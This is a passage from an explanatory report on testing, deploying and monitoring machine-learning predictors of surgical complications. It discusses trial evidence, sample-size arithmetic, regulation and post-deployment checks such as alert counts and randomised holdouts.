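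| Agreement with the model, kidney injury | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) |
| Clinicians' AUROC, death | 0.793 | 0.780 | 0.013 (−0.070 to 0.097) |
| Clinicians' AUROC, kidney injury | 0.734 | 0.688 | 0.046 (−0.003 to 0.091) |

The clinicians evidently saw the predictions and adjusted their risk estimates towards them, but chance could explain the small improvements in how well they ranked patients. Clinicians who copied the models should have done much better, because the models had AUROCs of 0.91 for death and 0.90 for kidney injury on stored records. Converting a probability to one of five levels loses some information, but probably not enough to lower an AUROC from 0.90 to 0.73. More likely, the models ranked these live patients less well than the patients in the original test.

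The trial's results are also too imprecise to support its firm conclusion that machine-learning assistance did not improve clinicians' performance. Fritz and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference of 0.07 in AUROC would matter, and both confidence intervals include 0.07. The interval for death implies a standard error of about 0.043, which gave the trial less than a 40% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.07, although its designers had aimed for 80%. They had expected AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.91, but the observed values were closer to 0.5, where AUROC is harder to estimate precisely.

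Periop ORACLE is indirect evidence for a preoperative clinic. The clinicians made their ratings after surgery had begun, when it was too late to treat anaemia or start an exercise programme, and they weren't the ones caring for the patient. The trial shows that agreement with a model is a poor measure of accuracy, so a hospital shouldn't count it as a success when staff start to accept a tool's predictions.

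### Acting on the prediction: TECTONICS

Periop ORACLE ran inside TECTONICS, a much larger trial of the St. Louis control tower itself. Each day, software randomly assigned every operating room to either support from the tower or usual care. In the supported rooms, the tower's staff sent the anaesthesia team recommendations based on the patient's record, and contacted the team again if an alert during the operation seemed to need action. The staff could see machine-learned forecasts as they worked. *Protocol for the Effectiveness of an Anesthesiology Control Tower System* (King, Abraham and colleagues, 2019) describes a plan to update the forecast of death every five minutes.

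*Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) reports the final results of the trial, which covered 71,927 patients between July 2019 and January 2023. None of the four main outcomes differed significantly between the groups.

| Outcome | Tower support | Usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
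| Death within 30 days | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.01 (0.87 to 1.16) |
| Respiratory failure | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.09) |
| Acute kidney injury | 7.0% | 7.1% | 0.99 (0.92 to 1.06) |
| Delirium in intensive care | 32.6% | 32.1% | 1.02 (0.94 to 1.10) |

These results are disappointing for the control tower, but they provide little evidence about the predictor. The tower's staff monitored patients in both groups with the same software, and randomisation decided only whether they passed on their advice. The trial therefore tested the effect of the advice, not of the predictions alone. The advice also drew on the patient's record, physiological alerts, treatment guidelines and an anaesthesiologist's opinion. Either a useless forecast or an excellent one attached to unhelpful advice could have produced these results. In addition, while Periop ORACLE was running, staff did about half of the reviews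 without the predictions, as its design required.

Most patients in the supported rooms got no individual advice. The tower's staff reviewed 11,812 of the 35,302 cases (33%) and passed on alerts for 2,044 (6%). In a sample of contacts the researchers checked, the operating-room staff followed the advice about half the time.

A benefit confined to the third of patients who were reviewed would be hard to see in an average over all patients. The confidence interval for kidney injury allows for an overall reduction of up to 8%. If only the reviewed patients benefited, and their risk was the same as other patients', the reviews could have prevented up to 24% of their kidney injuries (8 ÷ 0.33). If the reviewed patients were sicker and accounted for half of all kidney injuries, the limit would be 16%. So the service, as the hospital ran it, made little or no difference to surgical patients as a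 whole, but may have helped some of those it reached.

The protocol's sample size calculation assumed that the tower would cut deaths from 2% to 1.5% across all patients in the supported rooms, and did not account for only a third of them being reviewed. If those patients were at average risk, the reviews would have had to prevent three-quarters of their deaths to achieve that reduction.

### Changing care and prediction together: AID-SURG

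The most encouraging results come from AID-SURG, a Danish study of colorectal cancer surgery published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis (2026) summarise it in *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making*. The researchers trained a model on the national records of 18,403 patients to predict death within a year of surgery. They validated it on 806 patients and then used it to plan the care of 194 others. Each patient's predicted risk determined which of four care bundles they received, with more intensive measures for patients at higher risk.

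Severe complications followed 19.1% of operations among the 194 patients, compared with 28.0% under standard care. Medical complications fell from 37.3% to 23.7%, and readmissions also fell. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences. The difference in severe complications was 8.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points if the standard-care group was the 806 patients used for validation.

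The hospital changed several things at once, which makes the model's effect hard to isolate. The standard-care patients had their operations before the new system, without the model or the four care bundles. Later patients had both, and surgical technique, staffing or the mix of patients may also have changed by then.

| | Standard care | Four care bundles |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons judge the risk | 28.0% (earlier patients) | Not tested |
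| The model helps to judge the risk | Not tested | 19.1% (later patients) |

A hospital deciding whether to replace its surgeons' judgement with a predictor needs to compare the two cells on the right, for patients treated over the same period. AID-SURG reports data for only one of them. If severe complications would have fallen to 25% anyway, and the bundles would have lowered them to 19.1% with surgeons choosing who got which, then the model contributed nothing, and the published figures would be the same.

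Adjusting statistically for age and illness can make the earlier and later patients more comparable, but it can't separate the model's effect from that of the bundles, because no patient had one without the other. The bundles could plausibly account for much of the improvement. They included physical training and better nutrition, and their designers drew on PREHAB, an international project on preparing patients for surgery.

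Reports of the study have often credited the software. The University of Copenhagen's *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence* puts the fall in complications at 32–36% "when the AI tool was used" and mentions the tailored training and nutrition only as background. Those percentages are correct for the whole package of model and tailored care, so a hospital that installed the model without changing its care would have no reason to expect them.

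### Changing only the prediction: AIDPRO-CRC

The same Danish group is now running the comparison that AID-SURG lacked. In AIDPRO-CRC, a randomised trial, every patient gets one of the same four care bundles, which are already standard at the participating hospitals. A surgeon assigns the bundle with the model's help in one arm and without it in the other. Zealand University Hospital's *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial* describes the method of risk assessment as the only difference between the arms. Both arms run at the same hospitals over the same period, so neither the bundles nor calendar time can explain a difference between them.

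Before randomisation, the surgeon enters the model's 12 inputs for every patient into a shared application. Depending on the trial arm, the application then either displays the model's estimate or asks the surgeon to choose a risk group. According to an earlier version of Zealand University Hospital's *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial*, the groups correspond to a risk of death within a year of under 1%, 1–5%, 5–15% and over 15%. Patients in the two higher-risk groups may wait two to four weeks longer for surgery while staff help them get fitter. Surgeons can overrule the model but must record doing so. Patients don't know which arm they are in.

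Surgeons in the control arm may judge risk better than they would in ordinary practice. They have to gather the same 12 facts and put each patient in a group with a stated range of risk, which is more systematic than forming an unaided impression. They may also learn from the model's estimates for their other patients. Both effects would shrink the difference between the arms, so the trial will compare the model with surgeons' judgement near its best.

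The choice of main outcomes is a bigger limitation. The earlier registration planned for 1,600 patients, with complications within 30 days as the primary outcome. By January 2026, according to the registry copy on the website Syfrah, the target was 1,200 patients and there were three primary outcomes:

- the cost of the care bundles per patient
- clinicians' opinions of the software
- how much clinicians' treatment plans vary, in a simulation with written cases

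Complications within 90 days are now a secondary outcome. With 600 patients in each arm, the trial has a 93% chance of detecting a saving of about $95 per patient, assuming that surgeons tend to put too many patients in the high-risk groups.

A tool can cut the cost of the bundles by putting fewer patients in the expensive ones, whether or not it picks the right patients. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on what happens to complications, and the trial is too small to measure those precisely. If about 19% of patients have a severe complication, as in AID-SURG, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of 6 points or more. That is two-thirds of the entire AID-SURG improvement, and the tool would have to achieve it just by changing who gets which bundle. If the trial found identical complication rates in the two arms, the margin of error would be about 4.5 points, so the model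 could save money while causing 4 more severe complications per 100 patients without the trial showing it.

Surgeons who all follow the same estimate will agree with one another on treatment plans, so more agreement wouldn't by itself show that the plans had improved. Periop ORACLE found that clinicians can come to agree with a model without becoming more accurate. The simulation also presents the model's estimates in the new software and the other cases in each hospital's usual format, so any difference could be partly due to a clearer layout.

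AIDPRO-CRC enrolled its first patient on 24 October 2025. In January 2026, four of the seven hospitals were recruiting, and the researchers expected to finish collecting primary outcome data in February 2027. Very few trials like it exist, and its results will be the most direct evidence so far on replacing surgeons' judgement, though they may show the effect on cost more clearly than the effect on harm.

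### How many patients a trial needs

Trials of predictors need to be large because most patients get the same care whichever tool the hospital uses. Suppose that a predictor changes the care of 20% of patients, all of whom gain a clinic visit they would not otherwise have had. Their risk of a complication is 20%, and the visit prevents a quarter of complications. The overall complication rate falls by

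0.20 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.01, or one percentage point

The visits reduce the risk of the patients who get them by 5 points, but the other 80% of patients dilute the difference to a fifth of that. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between complication rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients in each arm is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ d²

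For a fall from a base rate of 16% to 15%, the formula gives about 20,500 patients in each arm. Because it divides by the square of the difference, any further dilution of the effect sharply increases the number of patients needed. If clinicians acted on only half of the new flags, the difference would be half a percentage point and each arm would need about 83,000 patients.

Replacing a rule is harder still to test than adding flags to it. If the clinic has a fixed number of places, every patient who gains one displaces somebody else. Suppose that 10% of patients gain a visit and have a 25% risk, while another 10% lose theirs and have a 15% risk. The predictor is clearly choosing better, but the overall complication rate falls by only

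0.10 × 0.25 × 0.25 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0025, or a quarter of a point

The remedy is the lottery described earlier, which randomises only the patients on whom the two tools disagree.

| Change in care | Whom researchers randomise | Difference | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of patients gain a visit | Everyone | 1 point | about 20,500 |
| 20% of patients gain a visit | Only those 20% | 5 points | about 900 |
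| 10% gain a visit and 10% lose one | Everyone | 0.25 points | about 335,000 |
| 10% gain a visit and 10% lose one | Only those 20% | 1.25 points | about 14,500 |

A hospital would have to run both tools on about 9,000 patients to find the 1,800 for the second design, which would take roughly two years at 5,000 operations a year. The last design would need 145,000 patients, which only a large group of hospitals could manage. AIDPRO-CRC could not have used this method without changing its procedure, because surgeons in the model's arm don't record their own choice of group before they see the estimate.

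A trial can also use a more sensitive measure than the complication rate. Days alive and out of hospital, a secondary outcome in AIDPRO-CRC, distinguishes a patient who went home after four days from one who stayed for twenty, which a yes-or-no outcome may not. A trial that measures how many high-risk patients received the intended care needs far fewer patients, but it doesn't show whether the care helped.

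### Randomising patients, clinicians or hospitals

Randomising individual patients needs the smallest sample, but the two arms can affect each other. A surgeon who sees predictions for half the patients may start to look for the same warning signs in the other half. If the arms share a clinic, extra flags in one can also use up appointments that patients in the other would have had. Reserving appointments for each arm prevents this.

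Researchers can keep the predictions away from the comparison group by randomising clinicians, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend, or whole hospitals. The cost is a larger trial. Patients of the same surgeon tend to have more similar outcomes than patients of different surgeons, so each additional patient from one surgeon adds less information. The required number of patients rises by a factor of

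1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of patients per surgeon or hospital. The intracluster correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between surgeons, or between hospitals. The table applies the formula to the trial with 20,500 patients in each arm. The correlations are invented but plausible.

| Whom researchers randomise | Patients each | ICC | Factor | Patients per arm |
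|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | – | – | 1 | 20,500 |
| Surgeons | 100 | 0.01 | 2 | 41,000 (about 410 surgeons) |
| Hospitals | 2,000 | 0.001 | 3 | 61,500 (about 31 hospitals) |
| Hospitals | 2,000 | 0.01 | 21 | 430,000 (about 215 hospitals) |

TECTONICS randomised operating rooms afresh each day, which kept each cluster down to a few patients and so lost little precision. But the same anaesthetists worked in supported rooms on some days and unsupported rooms on others, and could apply what they learned in the supported rooms to patients in the unsupported ones. A hospital testing a preoperative tool could randomise clinic days or booking weeks in a similar way, but would face the same problem.

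In a stepped rollout, every hospital eventually gets the tool, in a random order. For example, eight hospitals might start in pairs, with three months between pairs. Managers often prefer this to a trial in which half the hospitals never get the tool, and a health system that can't train everyone at once has to stagger the launch anyway. For most of the rollout, some hospitals have the tool and others don't, so researchers can estimate the trend over time, which AID-SURG's design did not allow. They still have to assume that the trend is similar in every hospital, and if hospitals introduced a new care bundle along with the tool, the two effects would be just as hard to separate.

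A promising rollout may need a follow-up trial, as remote monitoring of intensive care shows. Fritz and colleagues cite a stepped trial in one medical centre's intensive care units, where the death rate fell by nearly 2 percentage points after monitoring began. That result helped justify trying a similar service in operating rooms. Later trials that randomised whole units or hospitals found no effect on patients' outcomes.

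### Whether every tool should need a trial

The main argument for requiring a trial is that accuracy has been a poor guide to benefit. The models in St. Louis had AUROCs of about 0.9 on stored records, but they did not clearly improve clinicians' judgement, and the service that used them did not improve outcomes. A predictor can also do harm while its AUROC rises, as in the radiotherapy example. A before-and-after study may not reveal either problem.

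If a trial shows that a tool improves outcomes, clinicians may also trust it more and be more likely to act on its scores. The staff in Singapore trusted CARES-ML less because they had seen little evidence that it improved outcomes.

The strongest objection to requiring a trial before every switch is that it would favour whatever hospitals do now. Few hospitals tested their checklist in a trial before adopting it, and Duke's expert criteria would have caught fewer complications than the model and led to more needless referrals. If switching lowered the overall complication rate by a quarter of a percentage point, a trial that randomised all patients would need 670,000 of them to detect the improvement, so requiring one would in practice mean keeping the worse rule.

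Another objection is that trials are slow and the software changes while they run. In their 2019 protocol, King and colleagues planned to update the St. Louis models every six months. In February 2022, after the hospital had changed its record system, the team retrained the models used in Periop ORACLE. The final TECTONICS results came out in 2025, and by then a hospital could reasonably ask whether they applied to any model it might buy. A trial can partly answer this objection by testing the whole procedure, including how staff update the model, instead of a single version of the model.

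Some statisticians would also say that a trial of the predictor is unnecessary if earlier trials have shown that the care works. The hospital can then estimate the gain from net benefit, by counting how many more patients with complications the predictor finds. This assumes that the care prevents the same share of complications in the newly flagged patients as in the trial participants. That may well be true if both groups are frail older patients, but it is much less certain for a model like the one in AIDPRO-CRC, which predicts death within a year. Some patients are at high risk because their cancer is advanced, and an exercise programme may do little to lower that risk.

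These trials need many patients, but a single hospital can sometimes enrol enough. TECTONICS enrolled more than 35,000 patients in each arm at one hospital in three and a half years, enough to detect a one-percentage-point difference from a base rate of 16%. This was possible because software randomised the patients, the outcomes came from routine records, and an ethics board waived individual consent. AIDPRO-CRC, which requires written consent from each patient, has a target of 1,200. An ethics board is more likely to grant a waiver for a tool that advises anaesthetists than for one that can delay a cancer operation.

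The case for a trial depends mostly on how the flag changes care. It is strong when a prediction could lead staff to withhold an operation or an intensive care bed, or when the hospital is introducing costly care whose benefit is unproven. It is weaker when the predictor selects patients for the same number of places in an established clinic and has clearly outperformed the old rule in a silent run, because a mistake there does less harm and a trial is least likely to detect the difference. Even then, a health system that has to introduce the tool in stages can randomize the order at little extra cost.

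## Deciding whether to deploy, and watching the tool afterwards

A hospital can add a predictor's flags to those of its existing rule, replace the rule with the predictor, or treat a low predicted risk as a reason to withhold care. The software may be the same in all three cases, but a wrong prediction does different harm in each, so the hospital needs different evidence before it starts.

| Use | What an error does | Minimum evidence | Who can override |
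|---|---|---|---|
| Add the predictor's flags to the rule's | Fills an appointment that another patient could have used | A silent run that counts the extra flags and the complications among those patients | Clinic staff can decline a referral |
| Replace the rule | Takes an appointment from a patient the rule would have flagged | A silent run in which the predictor does better at equal workload, and a review of the patients only the rule caught | The surgeon or anaesthetist can add any patient |
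| Withhold care from patients with a low score | Leaves a patient who needs care without it | A randomised trial that measures harm, including in the groups the model is most likely to misjudge | Any clinician treating the patient can restore the care |

Using a score to withhold care needs the strongest evidence, partly because mistakes are hard to notice. A clinic doctor who sees a needlessly referred patient can notice the mistake, but when a low score takes a patient off the list, nobody may look again until something goes wrong. Stored records are also a poor guide to whether care can be safely withdrawn, because these patients may have done well only because they received it.

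Skipping the clinic visit for patients whom a model rates low-risk could be dangerous, even if few of them die. In the Leeds records that Kotzé and colleagues analysed, only 0.6% of the patients whom their model rated low-risk died within 30 days, but anaesthetists had rated 52 of the 70 who died as high-risk.

A trial that withholds care can be smaller than one that replaces a rule, because it changes care for everyone in one arm. If 2% of low-score patients have a severe complication with or without the clinic visit, ruling out an increase of one percentage point would take about 3,100 patients in each arm.

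Medicare's WISeR pilot, which uses AI to help decide whether to authorise treatments in advance, gives an idea of how often clinicians disagree with software that can withhold care. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and clinical review raised that to 84%, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Reviewers approved about 22 of every 38 requests the software had not approved. They may sometimes have been too lenient, but without review those requests would not have been approved.

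The developers of the Danish colorectal tool avoid part of this problem by restricting its use. Zealand University Hospital specifies in the trial's registration that the tool is not for emergencies or for deciding whether a patient should have surgery.

### Flagging a patient when either tool does

A cautious hospital may want to keep its rule and refer anyone whom either the rule or the predictor flags. This can't lower sensitivity, but it can't lower workload either. The combined figures are

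workload = rule's workload + predictor's workload − share of all patients whom both flag

sensitivity = rule's sensitivity + predictor's sensitivity − share of patients with a complication whom both flag

The Leeds study is useful here because it reports the overlap. In the table, the anaesthetists' ratings serve as the existing rule, and the outcome is death within 30 days.

| Who goes on the list | Patients flagged | Deaths among them | Sensitivity |
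|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetists' choices | 4,125 (27%) | 163 | 83% |
| Model's choices | 3,021 (20%) | 126 | 64% |
| Anyone either one flags | 4,954 (32%) | 178 | 91% |
| Only patients both flag | 2,192 (14%) | 111 | 57% |

Adding the model's flags to the anaesthetists' list would have brought in 829 more patients, 15 of whom died. Choosing 829 patients at random would have added only two or three who died. Whether 829 extra appointments are worth it depends on what the clinic could have done for those 15 patients.

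Corey and colleagues did not publish the overlap between the patients flagged by the model and those flagged by the expert criteria at Duke, so the same calculation gives only a wide range. Referring everyone flagged by either one would have meant seeing between 55% and 79% of the older patients and catching between 77% and 100% of the complications. Even the lowest workload, 55%, is far above the 35% that Duke's clinicians could handle.

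If the two methods had picked patients independently, both among those who had a complication and among those who did not, the combined list would have covered 68% of patients and 94% of complications.

| Flagged by | Patients | Complications |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,141 | 538 (47%) |
| Model only | 792 | 195 (25%) |
| Criteria only | 1,961 | 159 (8%) |
| Neither | 1,840 | 57 (3%) |

With these figures, a hospital that uses the criteria and has a threshold of 10% should add the patients whom only the model flags and drop those whom only the criteria flag, which amounts to replacing the criteria with the model. A hospital with a threshold of 5% would want to include patients flagged by either tool, but it could instead lower the model's threshold until the model alone flagged 68% of patients. The model would then match the combined list if the patients it added had a complication rate of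 about 8%, which is plausible for people just below its old threshold of 14.4%. Before paying to maintain two tools, a hospital should check that the combination beats the better tool alone at the same workload.

Requiring both tools to agree has the opposite effect. In this example, it would flag 20% of patients, with a PPV of 47%, but miss 43% of complications. That might suit allocating intensive care beds better than allocating clinic visits.

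### What the law and official guidance require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some predictors as medical devices and not others. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January, lists four conditions that software must meet to fall outside the device rules:

- it does not analyse medical images, signals such as an ECG trace, or patterns of repeated measurements
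- it works from ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and single test results
- it supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing it
- it lets the professional check the basis of a recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software

One example in the guidance is close to preoperative prediction: software that estimates a patient's risk of complications and death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for a clinician to use in planning. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for such software, but it does intend to enforce them if the software predicts death in hospital from near-real-time measurements and prompts staff to escalate care immediately.

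By the same reasoning, a predictor that uses health records to suggest a clinic visit could probably stay outside the device rules. The Johns Hopkins predictor would be a device because it analyses ECGs, and so would P-WIN, which warns intensive care staff that a child is deteriorating. Software that cancelled a patient's appointment without a clinician's decision would also have trouble meeting the third condition.

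The fourth criterion may be hard for complex models to meet. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, the training data and the validation results. It also recommends making clinicians aware when a patient's data are missing, so a predictor that replaces a missing blood test result with the median should display that it has done so. The FDA warns of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. This includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt, which is a risk for every patient the predictor does not flag.

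Hospitals will soon lose a source of information about predictive tools. Since January 2025, suppliers of federally certified record software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they offer, including how they validated it and how they will maintain it. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule known as HTI-5, removes that requirement and a duty to manage the tools' risks. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

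ONC, the health department's technology office, argued that clinicians rarely opened these descriptions during care and that preparing them discouraged investment. Some commenters on the proposal replied that the descriptions were mainly for hospitals' purchasing and safety teams. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their contracts and to ask for them again at every update. That is sensible, though a small hospital may have little power to insist.

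The rules for hospitals that build their own predictors may also change. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has asked Congress for a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks Congress should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

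The European Union defines medical devices more broadly. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is usually at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes, and belongs in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. The Danish colorectal tool is a class IIa device that the developers made for the participating hospitals. They justify this by saying that no equivalent product with a CE mark, the sign that a device may be sold in the EU, meets these patients' needs. They designed the AIDPRO-CRC trial partly to provide the evidence for a CE mark.

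The EU's AI Act adds duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which can include AI in medical devices. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

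In Great Britain, software with a medical purpose comes under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Since June 2025, amended rules have required manufacturers to monitor their devices in use more closely and to report serious incidents within 15 days. A hospital therefore needs a way to tell the supplier quickly when a predictor may have contributed to harm.

Accreditors have begun to publish expectations too, but so far these are voluntary. In 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with an industry group, the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance recommends that hospitals name the people responsible for monitoring, test tools locally, report safety events and keep the governing board informed. Tools that inform clinical decisions need more frequent checks than administrative ones.

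The Joint Commission now offers a certificate based on this work. Hackensack Meridian Health, New Jersey's largest health network, was the first to earn it, according to the network's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026). The programme covers how an organisation manages AI and does not certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. A hospital with the certificate still has to show that its predictor works.

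### What to track, and when to switch back

The Joint Commission's monitoring advice includes no numerical triggers, and hospitals can't take many from research either, since Mevik found no large studies of surgical tools after deployment. The table gives invented triggers for a hospital that books 100 patients a week, expects the tool to flag 20 of them and has a complication rate of 16%.

| Measure | How often | Expected | Trigger |
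|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | Weekly | 20 | Under 8 or over 32 |
| Patients with no score in time | Weekly | 2% or less | Over 5% |
| Patients missing an important input | Weekly | Same as in the silent run | Twice that rate |
| Flags that clinicians override | Every four weeks | 10% | Under 2% or over 25% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) for complications | Quarterly | 0.87 to 1.13 | Under 0.8 or over 1.2 |
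| Sensitivity in each patient group | Yearly | Same as in the silent run | A fall too large to be chance |

The limits on the weekly number of flags should be wide enough that staff don't learn to ignore the alarms. If nothing had changed, the number would fall outside 8 to 32 by chance only about once in ten years. Limits of 16 to 24 would raise a false alarm roughly every four weeks.

The override rate needs both an upper and a lower limit. A rise may mean the predictor has started to flag the wrong patients, while a fall to almost nothing may mean clinicians have stopped checking its flags. Staff should record a reason for each override and note which patients they add to the list, since those are the ones they think the predictor missed.

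Complications take longer to count. A quarter's results arrive at least a month after it ends and would include about 208 expected complications, enough to detect a 20% error in the average risk. Sensitivity by group takes longer still to measure. A group that makes up 5% of patients would have about 42 complications in a year, so the estimate of its sensitivity would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

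Each trigger needs an action and a person with the authority to take it. If scores are missing or the number of flags is far outside its limits, that person should switch back to the old rule that day and investigate afterwards. If the complication rate is unusual, that person should investigate first, because there may be a harmless explanation.

Switching back is possible only if the old rule still works. The hospital should keep the checklist up to date, make sure new staff know how to use it, and practise switching back before launch. Scoring one patient in ten with the old rule would keep staff in practice and let the hospital keep comparing the two methods. In the Danish trial, the organisers can disable every investigator's access remotely if they stop the study.

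Updates to the model can make earlier test results unreliable. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of any change to the model, and the hospital should run the new version without showing its predictions to clinicians while the old one stays in use. The hospital should also do an extra check after changes to its own systems, such as a new laboratory or new diagnosis codes.

### A sepsis predictor that a hospital switched off

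A case from outside surgery shows why a hospital needs both quick and slow checks. The University of Michigan's hospital deactivated a sepsis predictor supplied by Epic, the maker of its electronic health record, in April 2020 because covid-19 had changed the mix of patients and caused spurious alerts, according to Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

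A simple count of alerts was enough to reveal the change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports on 24 hospitals that used the predictor. Around the start of the pandemic, total alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled.

But the predictor had performed poorly at Michigan even before the pandemic, which a count of alerts could not show. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked its scores for 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. The predictor flagged 6,971 stays, including 843 of those with sepsis, so its sensitivity was 33% and its PPV was 12%. Flagging the same number of stays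 at random would have caught 18% of those with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Running the original version silently and checking its predictions against patient outcomes could have revealed its low sensitivity at Michigan Medicine before any clinician received an alert.

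### When falling accuracy is good news

Successful care can make a predictor look less accurate, as Wingert and colleagues warned. Suppose a predictor flags 200 of 1,000 patients, and 50 of them would have a complication without extra care. The clinic prevents 40% of those complications. The table compares this predictor with one that has deteriorated, perhaps because an input stopped arriving, at a hospital where the clinic prevents no complications.

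| | Complications among flagged patients | Complications among the rest | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 50 | 50 | 50% | 25% |
| The clinic works | 30 | 50 | 37.5% | 15% |
| The predictor has deteriorated | 30 | 70 | 30% | 15% |

Sensitivity and PPV fall in both cases. The total number of complications falls only when the clinic works, but in a real hospital it also changes with the mix of patients and operations. Staff need to know which case applies before they recalibrate the predictor.

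A randomised holdout can distinguish the two situations. The software picks a random fifth of the flagged patients and doesn't display their flags, so they get the care they would have had without the predictor. If 25% of the held-out patients have a complication, compared with 15% of those the clinic saw, the predictor still finds high-risk patients and the clinic is helping them. If both rates are 15%, the predictor has deteriorated and the visits aren't preventing complications. Reliably detecting the difference between 25% and 15% would require about 860 flagged patients, including 170 in the holdout, which would take ten months at 20 flags a week.

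Some held-out patients will have complications that a visit would have prevented. The hospital can limit this harm by holding out only patients whom the old rule would not have flagged, so that nobody gets less care than before the launch. It would then have fewer patients to draw on and need longer to get an answer. If the clinic can't see everyone who is flagged, it could choose by lottery among patients with similar predicted risks, which would provide the same comparison without leaving any appointment empty. Either design needs ethical review, and the hospital should stop holding patients out once it has clear evidence that the visits prevent complications.
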